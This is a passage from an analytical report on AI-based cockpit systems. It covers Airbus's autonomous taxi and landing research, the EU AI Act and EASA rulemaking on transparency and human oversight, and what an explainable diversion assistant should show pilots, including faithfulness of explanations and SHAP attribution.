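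More varied training data should help. Stoschek explains that Acubed collects images in flight and adds synthetic ones to cover conditions missing from the real data. Synthetic images can only show the kinds of glare or worn paint that developers have thought of. The slides include landing guidance at dusk and at night in Phoenix, statistical testing, and trials on the kind of computer that would be used in flight. They label the data as examples to illustrate the principle, so the data are not evidence of how well the system performs.

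### ATTOL and DragonFly

Airbus started its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project in June 2018 to find out whether an airliner could do all three using image recognition, without ILS. The test aircraft was an A350-1000. Airbus (2020) announced the end of the project after more than 500 flights. About 450 of them collected video for developing the algorithms, and only six tested the autonomous functions, with five take-offs and landings on each.

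The tests included 30 automatic landings in total, which are enough to show that the method can work but give little indication of how often it would fail. Airbus gave no accuracy figures in the announcement. Even 30 perfect landings would not rule out a failure rate of one in 20, because a system with that rate would have about a one-in-five chance of completing 30 landings without a failure. Business Insider reported that the tests had opened the door to fully autonomous flights, but 30 landings are weak evidence for that claim.

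DragonFly followed in November 2020. Airbus wanted it to handle conditions closer to airline service, including bad weather, late alignment with the runway and airfields without landing aids. In January 2023, Airbus (2023) announced that it was testing automated emergency diversion, automatic landing and taxi assistance on an A350-1000. It tested the taxi functions in real time at Toulouse-Blagnac Airport.

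The announcement is less informative than the one for ATTOL. Airbus said that the technologies had assisted pilots during landing and taxiing, but did not give the number of landings or the rates of missed obstacles and false alerts. It also said it was starting work on a new generation of computer vision algorithms for both tasks. This suggests Airbus thought the existing algorithms needed improvement, but doesn't show where they fell short.

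### Optimate

Pilots still steer by hand on the ground, although the autopilot can fly most of the route. Airbus launched Optimate in 2023 to develop automatic taxiing and collision protection. It did much of the testing with an electric truck, call sign OPTI1, that had a replica A350 cockpit. Airbus (2024) listed lidar, external cameras, inertial sensors, GPS, and satellite and 5G links among the truck's equipment. It also had 4D radar, which measures an object's speed as well as its position in three dimensions.

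Pierre Bizet, a pilot and engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that software needs to know where aircraft are to the centimetre on the ground, whereas a precision of metres is enough in the air. An A350's wings span 64.7 metres, so its wingtips can hit something far from the taxiway's centreline. The truck's collision software had to allow for wings of that size. Engineers can use a truck to test the software in real traffic at little cost, but its cameras are closer to the ground than an A350's, so a network that works on the truck still needs testing on the aircraft.

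The truck operated in traffic at Toulouse and at Paris Charles de Gaulle. The software was meant to keep it on the taxiway, stop it for obstacles and keep it from entering a runway in front of an aircraft. Other software predicted traffic and proposed taxi routes. Aerospace America also asked for initial results and measures of success, but Airbus declined to provide them.

The published test hours therefore mostly measure effort. Airbus expected the truck to complete thousands of hours (*Meet Optimate, an extra pair of eyes and ears for pilots*, 2024). In June 2026, Rigaud put the total at more than 400 (Min, *Airbus at Vivatech*, 2026). Airbus announced the end of the test campaign on 8 October 2026, and *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) gave a final figure of 500 hours on the tarmac.

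Airbus also moved some of the technology to an A350-1000, which began ground tests in real traffic in March 2025. Airbus originally planned to finish with an automated gate-to-gate flight in early 2026, but in June 2026 it still described that flight as upcoming. The final figure of 500 hours covers work on the ground, so it doesn't show whether the flight took place.

Airbus intended Optimate's virtual assistant to interpret clearances from air traffic control. If a controller tells the crew to taxi via Alpha and Bravo and hold short of runway 27, the assistant has to identify the words, match the taxiway names to the airport map and recognise that the route stops before the runway. If it misses "hold short", it could produce a plausible route across an active runway. A pilot who sees only the route has to compare it with the clearance from memory. Displaying the words the assistant identified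 would also let the pilot check each part. Airbus has said crews would operate the assistant from a tablet, but its descriptions don't cover what appears on the screen or whether a pilot must approve each clearance.

NASA and Boeing tried a different approach in tests that NASA described in 2026. Pilots received taxi guidance on cockpit displays or tablets instead of by voice, and the aircraft followed the digital route automatically. This avoids speech-recognition errors, but it only works if airports and air traffic control can send the route as data, whereas an assistant that uses speech recognition could work with controllers as they operate now.

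### The Vision Landing Application

Airbus presented the Vision Landing Application at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, from 17 to 20 June 2026. The application uses onboard cameras to analyse runway features in real time. It builds on ATTOL, DragonFly, Optimate and Auto'Mate, an Airbus project on automated air-to-air refuelling. Airbus (2026) invited visitors to try an AI-assisted landing at its booth. Xataka pointed out that the exhibit was there to explain the technology and that no aircraft landed as part of it. Airbus published no accuracy figures or flight-test results with its description.

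The computer has to be on the aircraft, where space and electrical power are limited. Airbus says its engineers must be able to see every line of code to design functions they can certify. They can do this for the conventional software, but seeing the code would not explain the network's output. Airbus is also exploring object recognition on board aircraft under an agreement with the French company Mistral AI (Airbus, 2026).

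Airbus presented Optimate's gate-to-gate flight as the last research step before it decides whether to turn the technology into a product. Certification would come after that decision.

### What crews saw and decided

Airbus has said more about what its systems do than about how crews interact with them. The table draws on the company's announcements and on press reports about the tests.

| Programme | What the crew saw or heard | What people had to decide or confirm | What the system did alone |
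|---|---|---|---|
| ATTOL | No display details in the announcement | For the first automatic take-off, pilots lined up the aircraft and then watched, according to Business Insider | Taxiing, take-off and landing |
| DragonFly | Audio alerts about obstacles, and guidance to the runway on an airport map | No details in the announcement | Automatic landing; the amount of speed control during taxiing is unclear |
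| Optimate | A virtual assistant on a tablet, and alerts | Controllers decided on proposed taxi routes; in the planned flight, the crew would accept or reject a suggested diversion | Taxiing in the truck, with protections that pilots could override |
| Vision Landing Application | No cockpit display in Airbus's description | No details | Analysis of runway features |

AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020) reported that the A350 taxied, took off and landed without pilot intervention. Test pilots work in planned conditions, know what the engineers are testing and are ready for the system to fail. Their success in supervising it is weak evidence that a tired airline crew at an unfamiliar airport would notice a wrong runway position.

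Pilots would be able to override Optimate's protections, unlike those in today's flight controls. An override makes sense on the ground, where stopping is usually safe but a falsely detected obstacle could leave an aircraft stuck on an active runway. Airbus has not explained in its announcements how the override would work. If pressing a pedal were enough, a pilot could override a false stop immediately, but could also cancel a correct one by accident.

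For landing, the main uncertainty is whether the pilots, the autopilot or both would use the position calculated from camera images. Airbus says it could guide "pilots and/or their aircraft". If it only appears on a display, the pilot can ignore it, and the system might be Level 1 on EASA's scale. If the autopilot follows it and continues the landing by itself, the system is closer to EASA's example of Level 2A. The crew would then have little time to deal with a disagreement between sources. At 60 metres above the runway, an aircraft on a normal approach is about 16 seconds from the ground, so the safest response to an alert would usually be to abandon the landing and investigate later.

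## Which transparency rules are in force and which are proposed

No binding aviation rule yet specifies what an AI-based system must explain to a pilot. If Airbus applied now to certify a camera-based landing aid, EASA would start from its ordinary airworthiness requirements, including CS 25.1302 on flight-deck equipment, and would probably add special conditions for the learned model. The European Union's general AI law includes transparency requirements, but it applies to aircraft only indirectly, and EASA has not finished the rules that would bring those requirements into aviation.

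### What Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. The requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, where Article 13 covers transparency and Article 14 covers human oversight.

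Under the Act, the provider develops a system and the deployer uses it. For an airliner, Airbus would be the provider and the airline the deployer. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* mostly concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, the human oversight measures, and maintenance. For a landing aid, the instructions might give the typical position error at each distance and warn that low sun or worn runway markings can increase it.

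Article 13 does not clearly require the system to explain each output. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could arguably comply with a good manual and a plain display, as long as the airline could interpret the display.

If MCAS had been a high-risk AI system, a duty of this kind would have kept Boeing from leaving it out of the 737 MAX manuals. The duty would have done little for the crew of Qantas 72, because a manufacturer can't describe a flaw it hasn't found. Such flaws are a bigger worry with learned models.

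Article 14 is closer to the pilot's situation. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to do. The second column illustrates them with a camera-based landing aid.

| What the person must be able to do | What it could mean on approach |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that glare can hide the runway, and notice when the camera position drifts away from the other sources |
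| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Train for cases in which a normal-looking runway position is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether the position comes from the camera alone or from several sensors |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Fly the approach by hand or use an ILS |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Disconnect the system and abandon the landing |

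The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build some measures into the system and leave others, such as training, to the deployer. This flexibility is useful in aviation because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a stop button makes sense only if the crew have another safe way to continue the flight.

The right to override is harder to transfer. Airbus's flight control protections overrule a pilot who pulls too hard, but they aren't AI. If Airbus built a similar protection around a learned model, a literal copy of Article 14 could require an override that weakened it. Regulators would have to decide whether the model was reliable enough to justify limiting the pilot, which is an aviation safety question that the AI Act wasn't written to settle.

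### Why the two articles don't apply directly to aircraft

Providers of products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of their own sector. For high-risk systems in products under Section B, the Act leaves nearly everything to the sector's own law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes the current Article 2(2) as part of a 2026 amendment. The article applies only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 to these systems, plus some provisions on supervised test environments once the sector's law has taken in the AI requirements. Articles 13 and 14 are not on the list. Article 60a lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions, which must still follow the sector's rules.

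Aviation follows the Section B approach. Article 108 of the AI Act amends the aviation Basic Regulation, the EU law that gives EASA its powers and lets the European Commission adopt more detailed aviation regulations. When the Commission adopts such regulations on AI systems that are safety components, it must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act into account. This duty falls on the Commission, so Airbus can't breach Article 108.

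The legal chain therefore has several links:

1. Articles 13 and 14 set general requirements for high-risk AI.
2. Article 108 tells the Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation regulations.
3. EASA drafts changes to those regulations, along with more detailed specifications.
4. The Commission adopts the regulations, and EASA adopts the specifications.
5. Airbus, the airlines and maintenance organisations then have to comply.

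In December 2026, the chain has reached the third link.

"Take into account" is a fairly weak instruction. The Commission must consider the requirements but can adapt them to aviation, and it must leave existing certification and enforcement arrangements alone. Its duty towards industrial machinery is much firmer. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it also requires the Commission to write AI requirements for machines that keep a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation has no such deadline or guaranteed level of protection. According to one recital in the amendment's explanatory preamble, the Section B laws are expected to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but a recital creates no duty by itself.

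The difference may matter less than it appears, because EASA examines each new airliner design before it enters service, whereas many manufacturers of machinery can assess their own products. Aircraft still have safety rules despite their weak link to the AI Act, but nobody can tell from Articles 13 and 14 what a future cockpit display will have to show.

Article 108 also covers only safety components. The legislators narrowed this term in 2026, after concluding that the old definition could make too many systems high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an AI system doesn't have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. Systems used only for convenience or performance optimisation fall outside the term, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A landing aid would clearly be a safety component. A tool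 that suggests a more economical cruising altitude might not be. Whether a tool that predicts pump failures is one would depend on whether other inspections would catch the failures it missed.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus, which the legislators adopted on 8 July 2026, also delayed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 don't bind anyone. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

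Article 108, however, has applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission must already take into account requirements that no provider has to meet yet. This timing is understandable because aviation rules take years to write.

According to EUR-Lex, the amendment also widened the Commission's duty by adding the same wording to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, which cover aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The original Article 108 covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The additions on aircrew and air operations are the most relevant to Airbus's systems, because awareness of automation bias depends at least as much on training and procedures as on the aircraft's design.

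Parts of the AI Act already apply to Airbus as an ordinary user of AI. One is Article 4 on AI literacy, which covers staff who work with AI systems, including engineers who use a language model to search documents. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposals, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez advised training organisations that staff must have a sufficient level of AI literacy, which was the original wording of Article 4. The amended Article 4 requires employers to take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

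### NPA 2025-07

EASA is writing the aviation rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into four parts. EASA first proposes a general framework in response to Chapter III, Section 2, and develops generic means of compliance and guidance to go with it. It then adapts the rules for the aviation domains in Article 108, and finally adapts those for other domains. The terms of reference place aerodromes in the last group, but the 2026 amendment has since brought them under the same duty as the rest.

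NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, covers the general framework. It has three layers, which appear in the full title that the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives:

- Detailed specifications state what an applicant has to achieve.
- Acceptable means of compliance describe ways of achieving it that EASA will accept. An applicant can propose another way but has to show that it works as well.
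- Guidance material explains the specifications and gives examples, without adding requirements.

For the landing aid, a specification might require that the crew get enough information to judge whether the runway position is usable. The means of compliance might describe simulator trials in which pilots must recognise unusable positions, and the guidance might give examples of suitable displays. These illustrations show how the layers fit together and are not wording from the proposal.

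The NPA covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, as Unmanned Airspace reported when the consultation opened. It is not tied to a particular technology or aviation domain. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, told Halldale that applicants would have to assess the risks of both ordinary system failures and AI-specific hazards before asking for authorisation.

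EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design should let operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. It said the proposal addresses problems including uncertain outputs and data from outside the intended operating domain. Both matter for a landing aid on approach to an unfamiliar runway. The proposal would also require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records that investigators can use.

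How much oversight a system needs would depend on its authority and its possible effect on safety. EASA's 2026 conference paper describes human oversight as a workable role that includes training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. This goes further than a right to override, because a crew who can disconnect a landing aid at any time still need to know when they should.

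EASA also proposes two limits that reduce the need for explanation. It would initially restrict how critical an AI-based system can be, and it would not allow a safety-related system to keep learning in service. Developers could retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled change. Pilots would therefore not have to work out whether the system had changed its behaviour since the previous flight, but they would still need to hear about updates that affected their work.

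The framework would not bind Airbus even if EASA adopted it unchanged. EASA can adopt specifications, means of compliance and guidance itself, but only the Commission can change the aviation regulations that create legal duties. A second NPA is supposed to link the framework to those regulations. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that may need to change. The most relevant to Airbus are those on initial airworthiness (aircraft design), continuing airworthiness (maintenance), air operations (use by airlines) and aircrew (pilot training).

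Public comments on the first NPA closed in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second NPA, which it had planned for 2026. After publishing the second NPA, EASA must consult on it and send the Commission an opinion before the Commission can adopt anything. This process normally takes well over a year.

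### Pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations, wants a stricter approach than EASA's. It told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. This position is hard to reconcile with the NPA, which covers Level 2, where a system can make some decisions. If the ECA's principle became law, a landing aid could show the pilot a position but probably couldn't decide at decision height to continue the landing.

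The ECA's position is also stricter than current practice, given the authority that Airbus's flight control protections already have. A better argument for its position is that learned models have no service record in airliners, while those protections have a long one. This supports giving learned models little authority at first, as EASA proposes, more than it supports a permanent ban.

The ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, this would rule out most neural networks, including those in Airbus's landing research. Developers could meet a requirement to record the inputs and outputs, test the model across its operating domain and warn the crew when it leaves that domain. This would also address the ECA's separate complaint that an AI-based system may reach the limits of its domain and invent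 an answer without warning the user.

The dispute over Level 2 may not affect airline crews for some time. Mitchell said that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, and he advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1. Some developers already do. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty but leaves the decision to the pilot. The wording of the Level 2 rules would matter more to an aircraft maker that wanted its autopilot to continue landings using a position derived from cameras.

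### The concept papers

EASA's concept papers cover explanations in much more detail than the AI Act does, but they are not themselves binding. Issue 02, published on 6 March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA can make an objective from Issue 02 binding on one project by writing it into a special condition. Another manufacturer with a different system might face different conditions.

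Project-by-project rules let EASA learn from real designs before it sets a general standard. They also make it harder for outsiders to find out which explanations EASA accepted as sufficient, because much of the evidence belongs to the applicant. A general specification would at least give pilots and airlines a public standard to compare a product with.

Issue 02 will probably also shape the binding rules, because the terms of reference for RMT.0742 name it as the basis for those rules. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA released on 3 June 2026, goes beyond the first NPA by covering Level 3 systems and more AI techniques. EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August and described it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Applicants can use Issue 03 to see where EASA's thinking is heading, but its objectives could still change.

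### The United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a strategy for the agency and its partners and sets no requirements for applicants. The FAA planned to work within the existing aviation safety system, introduce AI gradually beginning with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where it could. Congress has not passed a general AI law like the EU's that the FAA would have to take into account.

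The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. EASA draws a similar line by ruling out learning in service. The two agencies differ more in how they describe the human role. EASA calls some arrangements human-AI teaming, while the FAA warned against personifying AI and wanted people to treat it as a tool, with responsibility remaining with the humans and organisations that design and use it. The warning is sensible because "teaming" can suggest that the system shares responsibility for a landing. But engineers can't work out from the word "tool" what information a pilot needs from the system, and EASA's levels at least give them a starting point.

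The practical difference is smaller for a cockpit function. The FAA's requirements for flight-deck equipment, in section 25.1302, are very similar to EASA's, and the FAA can write special conditions for new features. If one agency asked for an explanation on the display and the other didn't, Airbus would probably build the display for the stricter agency and use it everywhere.

### Legal status in December 2026

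| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | EU law, with no direct application to certified aircraft | Mainly providers of other high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 108, and the 2026 additions | EU law | The European Commission, when it adopts aviation regulations | In force; Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026 |
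| CS 25.1302 and special conditions | Binding within a certification project | The applicant, such as Airbus | In use |
| NPA 2025-07 | None; a draft | Nobody | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending in September |
| Second NPA under RMT.0742 | None; a future draft | Nobody | Due in 2026; still to come in September |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Nobody, unless EASA applies an objective to a project | Available since March 2024 |
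| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Nobody | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Nobody outside the agency | Available since 2024 |

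## What an explanation to a pilot must contain

In objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 of Issue 02, EASA asks an applicant such as Airbus to identify which outputs need explaining and to give explanations that are clear, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. EASA suggests ways of meeting six of these eight objectives, but none for EXP-17, on validity, which is the hardest to meet with a learned model.

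### A diversion after a hydraulic failure

One of EASA's examples of a Level 1B system is an assistant that recommends where to divert. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes a prototype that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built. It runs on a tablet in the cockpit, evaluates 16 categories of information and ranks three airports. Without it, crews have to gather the weather, the state of the aircraft and the airline's preferences from separate systems, and DLR found that the decision can take up to 20 minutes. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so an airport may be out of reach by the time the crew chooses it.

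The rest of this section uses an example that is simpler than DLR's prototype, with illustrative airports and numbers. An airliner loses a hydraulic system in cruise. It can fly safely for a while, but its brakes are weaker and it now needs 2,300 metres of runway to land. A neural network gives each nearby airport a score out of 100, and the assistant recommends the airport with the highest score.

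| Illustrative data | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 18 min | 27 min | 35 min |
| Runway length | 2,500 m | 3,400 m | 3,600 m |
| Stopping margin (runway left over) | 200 m | 1,100 m | 1,300 m |
| Fuel on arrival | 6.1 t | 5.4 t | 4.7 t |
| Crosswind | 12 kt | 8 kt | 10 kt |
| Network's score | 60 | 84 | 79 |

Pilots already compare airports in a similar way. According to Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, DLR found that pilots' criteria include distance, fuel on arrival and stopping margin.

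### Need and clarity

Under EXP-10, the applicant should assess the need for an explanation separately for each output that matters to the pilot's task. Conventional software can calculate the flight time to Birch from distance, speed and wind, so the pilot needs little more than the number. The recommendation needs more explanation because it puts a longer runway ahead of a shorter flight, and a pilot might reasonably prefer the shorter flight.

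EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous. "Birch 1,100" would fail, since the number could be the runway length or the margin, and the Air Inter crew's confusion over "−33" shows how much a missing unit can matter. Colours can be ambiguous too. DLR's prototype marks the best airport green, the next yellow and the third pink, with no threshold for a good score. Green means normal on most cockpit displays, but here the green airport could be the least bad of three poor ones. A ring around each symbol fills as the rating improves, which helps if the pilot also looks at the ring.

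### Relevance and the six possible contents

An explanation meets EXP-12 if the pilot can use it to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. It doesn't have to be long. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two software agents direct simulated traffic on a display that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its next instruction. These few marks were enough for controllers to notice that the rule-based agent, Hawk, treated one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots as a problem, and to conclude that Hawk was too cautious.

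The same controllers couldn't work out why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. The marks showed which traffic Hawk had taken into account but not Hawk's goal. Goals are one of six kinds of information that EASA suggests an explanation could contain. The right-hand column applies all six to the diversion, and its entries together make up the assistant's full explanation.

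| Content | Why a pilot might want it | Full explanation for Birch (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To check that the system and the crew want the same thing | Land soon, with enough runway to stop safely. |
| Training context | To spot a situation unlike the training data | Training data: simulated diversions, few with this hydraulic failure. |
| Reasoning | To see which factors counted and how much | Stopping margin raised Birch's score by 32 compared with Alder. Flight time lowered it by 8. |
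| Situational factors | To compare the system's picture with the crew's | The hydraulic failure increases landing distance to 2,300 m. Birch's runway is 3,400 m and dry, with an 8-knot crosswind. |
| Trade-offs | To decide whether the crew would make the same choice | Birch takes 9 minutes longer than Alder and gives 900 m more margin. |
| Data sources | To notice old or conflicting data | Birch weather report, 14:20. Runway data, navigation database. Failure data, aircraft computers. |

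EASA offers these as a first set of criteria, and an applicant need not include all of them every time. The data sources may deserve more space than they usually get. EASA points out that two pilots can get different weather values from different sources, and that they need to use the same source. If the captain has a newer report for Birch than the assistant does, the captain can tell from the time "14:20". The training context is harder to use because a pilot can't do much with a description of a dataset during a flight, but "few with this hydraulic failure" is a good reason to check the recommendation more carefully.

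The short version of the explanation has only the trade-off and the facts behind it:

*Suggested: BIRCH, 27 min. Stopping margin 1,100 m. ALDER is 9 min closer, but its margin is 200 m.*

### Level of detail

Under EXP-13, the applicant should set the amount of detail according to the task, the situation, the pilot's expertise and the pilot's trust in the system. The situation matters most in the cockpit because reading takes time. People read ordinary prose at roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second. At that speed, the short version takes about 5 seconds and the full one about 20. In 20 seconds, an aircraft at 450 knots flies 2.5 nautical miles. Interruptions from radio calls and alerts would lengthen both reading times.

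Twenty seconds is little time in a decision that might take 20 minutes, so a crew dealing with the hydraulic failure would easily have time for the full version, but not if there were smoke in the cabin. Pilots in DLR's workshops told Niermann and colleagues that an urgent landing always brings a high workload, whatever the cause. Even without an emergency, a fuller display takes more effort to read. The second agent in the air traffic study, Falcon, displayed its plans for all the relevant aircraft at once, and the controllers told Procter and colleagues that this was useful but "a lot to interpret".

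Trust is a worse basis for choosing the level of detail, because a design that gave trusting pilots less information would give the least to those most likely to miss a mistake. EASA reasons that a pilot who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while a doubtful one may want more, and this is probably right about what pilots will ask for. Explanations also have uses besides building trust. EASA notes that one warning of a malfunction won't make the pilot trust the system more, and *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) suggests that extra transparency mainly helps pilots judge whether their trust is appropriate.

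Under EXP-14, users should be able to change the level of detail if the system allows customisation. EASA describes three arrangements: a default set by the designer, a preference set in advance by the user, and automatic adjustment within limits. Personal preferences suit a maintenance engineer working alone better than a crew. If the captain's tablet showed the short version and the first officer's showed the full one, only the first officer would see that the training data had few similar failures. The drawback of automatic adjustment is that the display changes just when the workload rises. Pilots would need to practise with the reduced version, since they would get that one in an emergency.

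### Timing and explanation on request

EXP-15 covers when the explanation is available, and EXP-16 lets the user ask for one or for more detail. Some of the explaining can happen before the flight, which EASA calls latent explainability. For example, a pilot who learned in training that the assistant puts stopping margin ahead of flight time can often work out why it recommends Birch without reading an explanation.

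During a flight, the right time to explain an action depends on the action's effect. For example, EASA says a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs and an unexpected change could startle them. In a time-critical situation, though, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards.

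EASA wrote this guidance around decisions and actions that the system takes. At Level 1B the crew decides, so the table below counts from their choice of airport.

| When | Short version (illustrative) | Full version, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crew choose | Suggested: BIRCH, 27 min. Stopping margin 1,100 m. ALDER is 9 min closer, but its margin is 200 m. | The six items above, with the data for all three airports |
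| While they are deciding | BIRCH still first. Crosswind now 12 kt. | The new weather report, the old and new scores, and the effect of giving one factor more weight |
| After they choose | Diverting to BIRCH. Stopping margin 1,100 m. | The data and ranking at the moment of the choice, and any later change that would put another airport first |

If the crew choose Alder, the last message should give Alder's margin of 200 metres instead of repeating the case for Birch. The crew may have information that the assistant lacks, such as a passenger's condition getting worse. DLR's prototype handles such disagreement fairly well. It displays the high-priority factors, and a crew who disagree can change the priorities and see a new ranking.

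The two versions do about equally well against EASA's objectives overall, but they fall short in different places.

| Objective | Short version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10: need | Covers the recommendation, which is the output that most needs reasons | Also covers the scores |
| EXP-11: clarity | Good; every number has a label and a unit | Weaker; the pilot has to know what a point of score means |
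| EXP-12: relevance | Partial; it compares two airports but omits the weather and the age of the data | Good; the crew can check the main facts and the trade-off |
| EXP-13: detail | Suits a high workload | Suits a quiet cruise, and is too long for an urgent landing |
| EXP-14: customisation | Meets it if pilots can choose which version opens first | The same |
| EXP-15: timing | Usable at once | Usable before the choice only if the crew have time |
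| EXP-16: on request | Fails unless one touch opens the full version | Supplies the extra detail |
| EXP-17: validity | Uncertain | Uncertain, with more statements to verify |

Issue 02 has two further objectives, EXP-18 and EXP-19, on warning users about doubtful outputs and unsafe operating conditions.

### How the need changes with the AI level

EASA expects the need for explanation to depend on how the system and the end user divide authority. A diversion system could be at any level from 1A to 3B.

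| AI level | What the system might do | What it would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Display data for nearby airports without ranking them | Nothing beyond what ordinary cockpit displays must make clear |
| 1B | Recommend Birch | Enough for the crew to judge the recommendation |
| 2A | Enter the route to Birch after the crew choose it | What it has done, and the reasons the crew need in order to work with it |
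| 2B | Debate the options with the crew and take over some of their tasks | Reasons that the crew can dispute, and its response to theirs |
| 3A | Divert a drone by itself | Whatever a supervisor needs to decide whether to override it |
| 3B | Divert a drone that has no supervisor | Nothing, because there is no end user |

The need for explanation grows up to Level 2B and disappears at Level 3B, although investigators would still want the records of a 3B flight. Level 3A may be the most difficult to design for, because a supervisor of several drones might have been watching another drone when one began to divert. The explanation would have to start with what had happened and then justify the response. This matters more now that EASA (2026) has drafted guidance for Level 3.

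NPA 2025-07 keeps operational explainability as a requirement. AviRail Consulting's *Praesentation KI in der Luftfahrt* (2025) identifies it as DS.AI 170 and summarises it as a duty to present the "why" at a suitable depth, which is close to EXP-12 and EXP-13 combined. A rule about depth does not specify how to test whether an explanation is valid. Slides by Waller indicate that EASA is also moving an objective about interaction with AI from ethics to explainability, and one about over-reliance from ethics to human factors.

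### Validity and faithfulness

Validity could mean that the facts in the explanation are true, for example that Birch has 1,100 metres to spare. A stricter reading would require faithfulness, meaning that the reasons on the display are the ones that determined the model's output.

An explanation can easily pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. Suppose the pilots whose decisions trained the network usually diverted to large airports, which tend to have long runways. The network might have learned to favour large airports and give little weight to stopping margin. Separate software then writes the explanation by finding Birch's biggest advantage over Alder, which is stopping margin. A pilot who checks the numbers will find them all correct. A month later Birch closes its long runway for repairs, and the network still recommends it because it's still a large airport. The software now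 displays some other true advantage, such as a lighter crosswind. Pilots who had concluded from the earlier display that the assistant gives stopping margin the most weight would be wrong.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) observes that much of the commentary on explainability accepts an explanation that matches a system's decisions even if it isn't the "one true" account of them. This view has some merit in the cockpit. The crew must decide whether Birch is a good place to land today, and true facts about Birch help them decide, however the network reached its recommendation. But those facts don't help the crew predict when the assistant will go wrong. A cautious designer could display "Birch: stopping margin 1,100 m" and use the word "because" only for reasons that had passed a test of faithfulness.

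Such a test needs a way to find out what influenced the network. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* separates methods that explain a whole system from those that explain a single output. A pilot judging one recommendation mostly needs a single-output method, and the usual candidates are attribution, saliency maps and counterfactuals.

### Feature attribution

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Cantero, Galafate and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems*, describe two common ones. LIME approximates the model near one case with a simpler model that people can read. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players according to what each contributed. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

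φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and *n* is the number of factors altogether. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have their real values and the rest have reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in score from adding factor *i*, and the first is a weight that averages this change over every order in which the factors could arrive.

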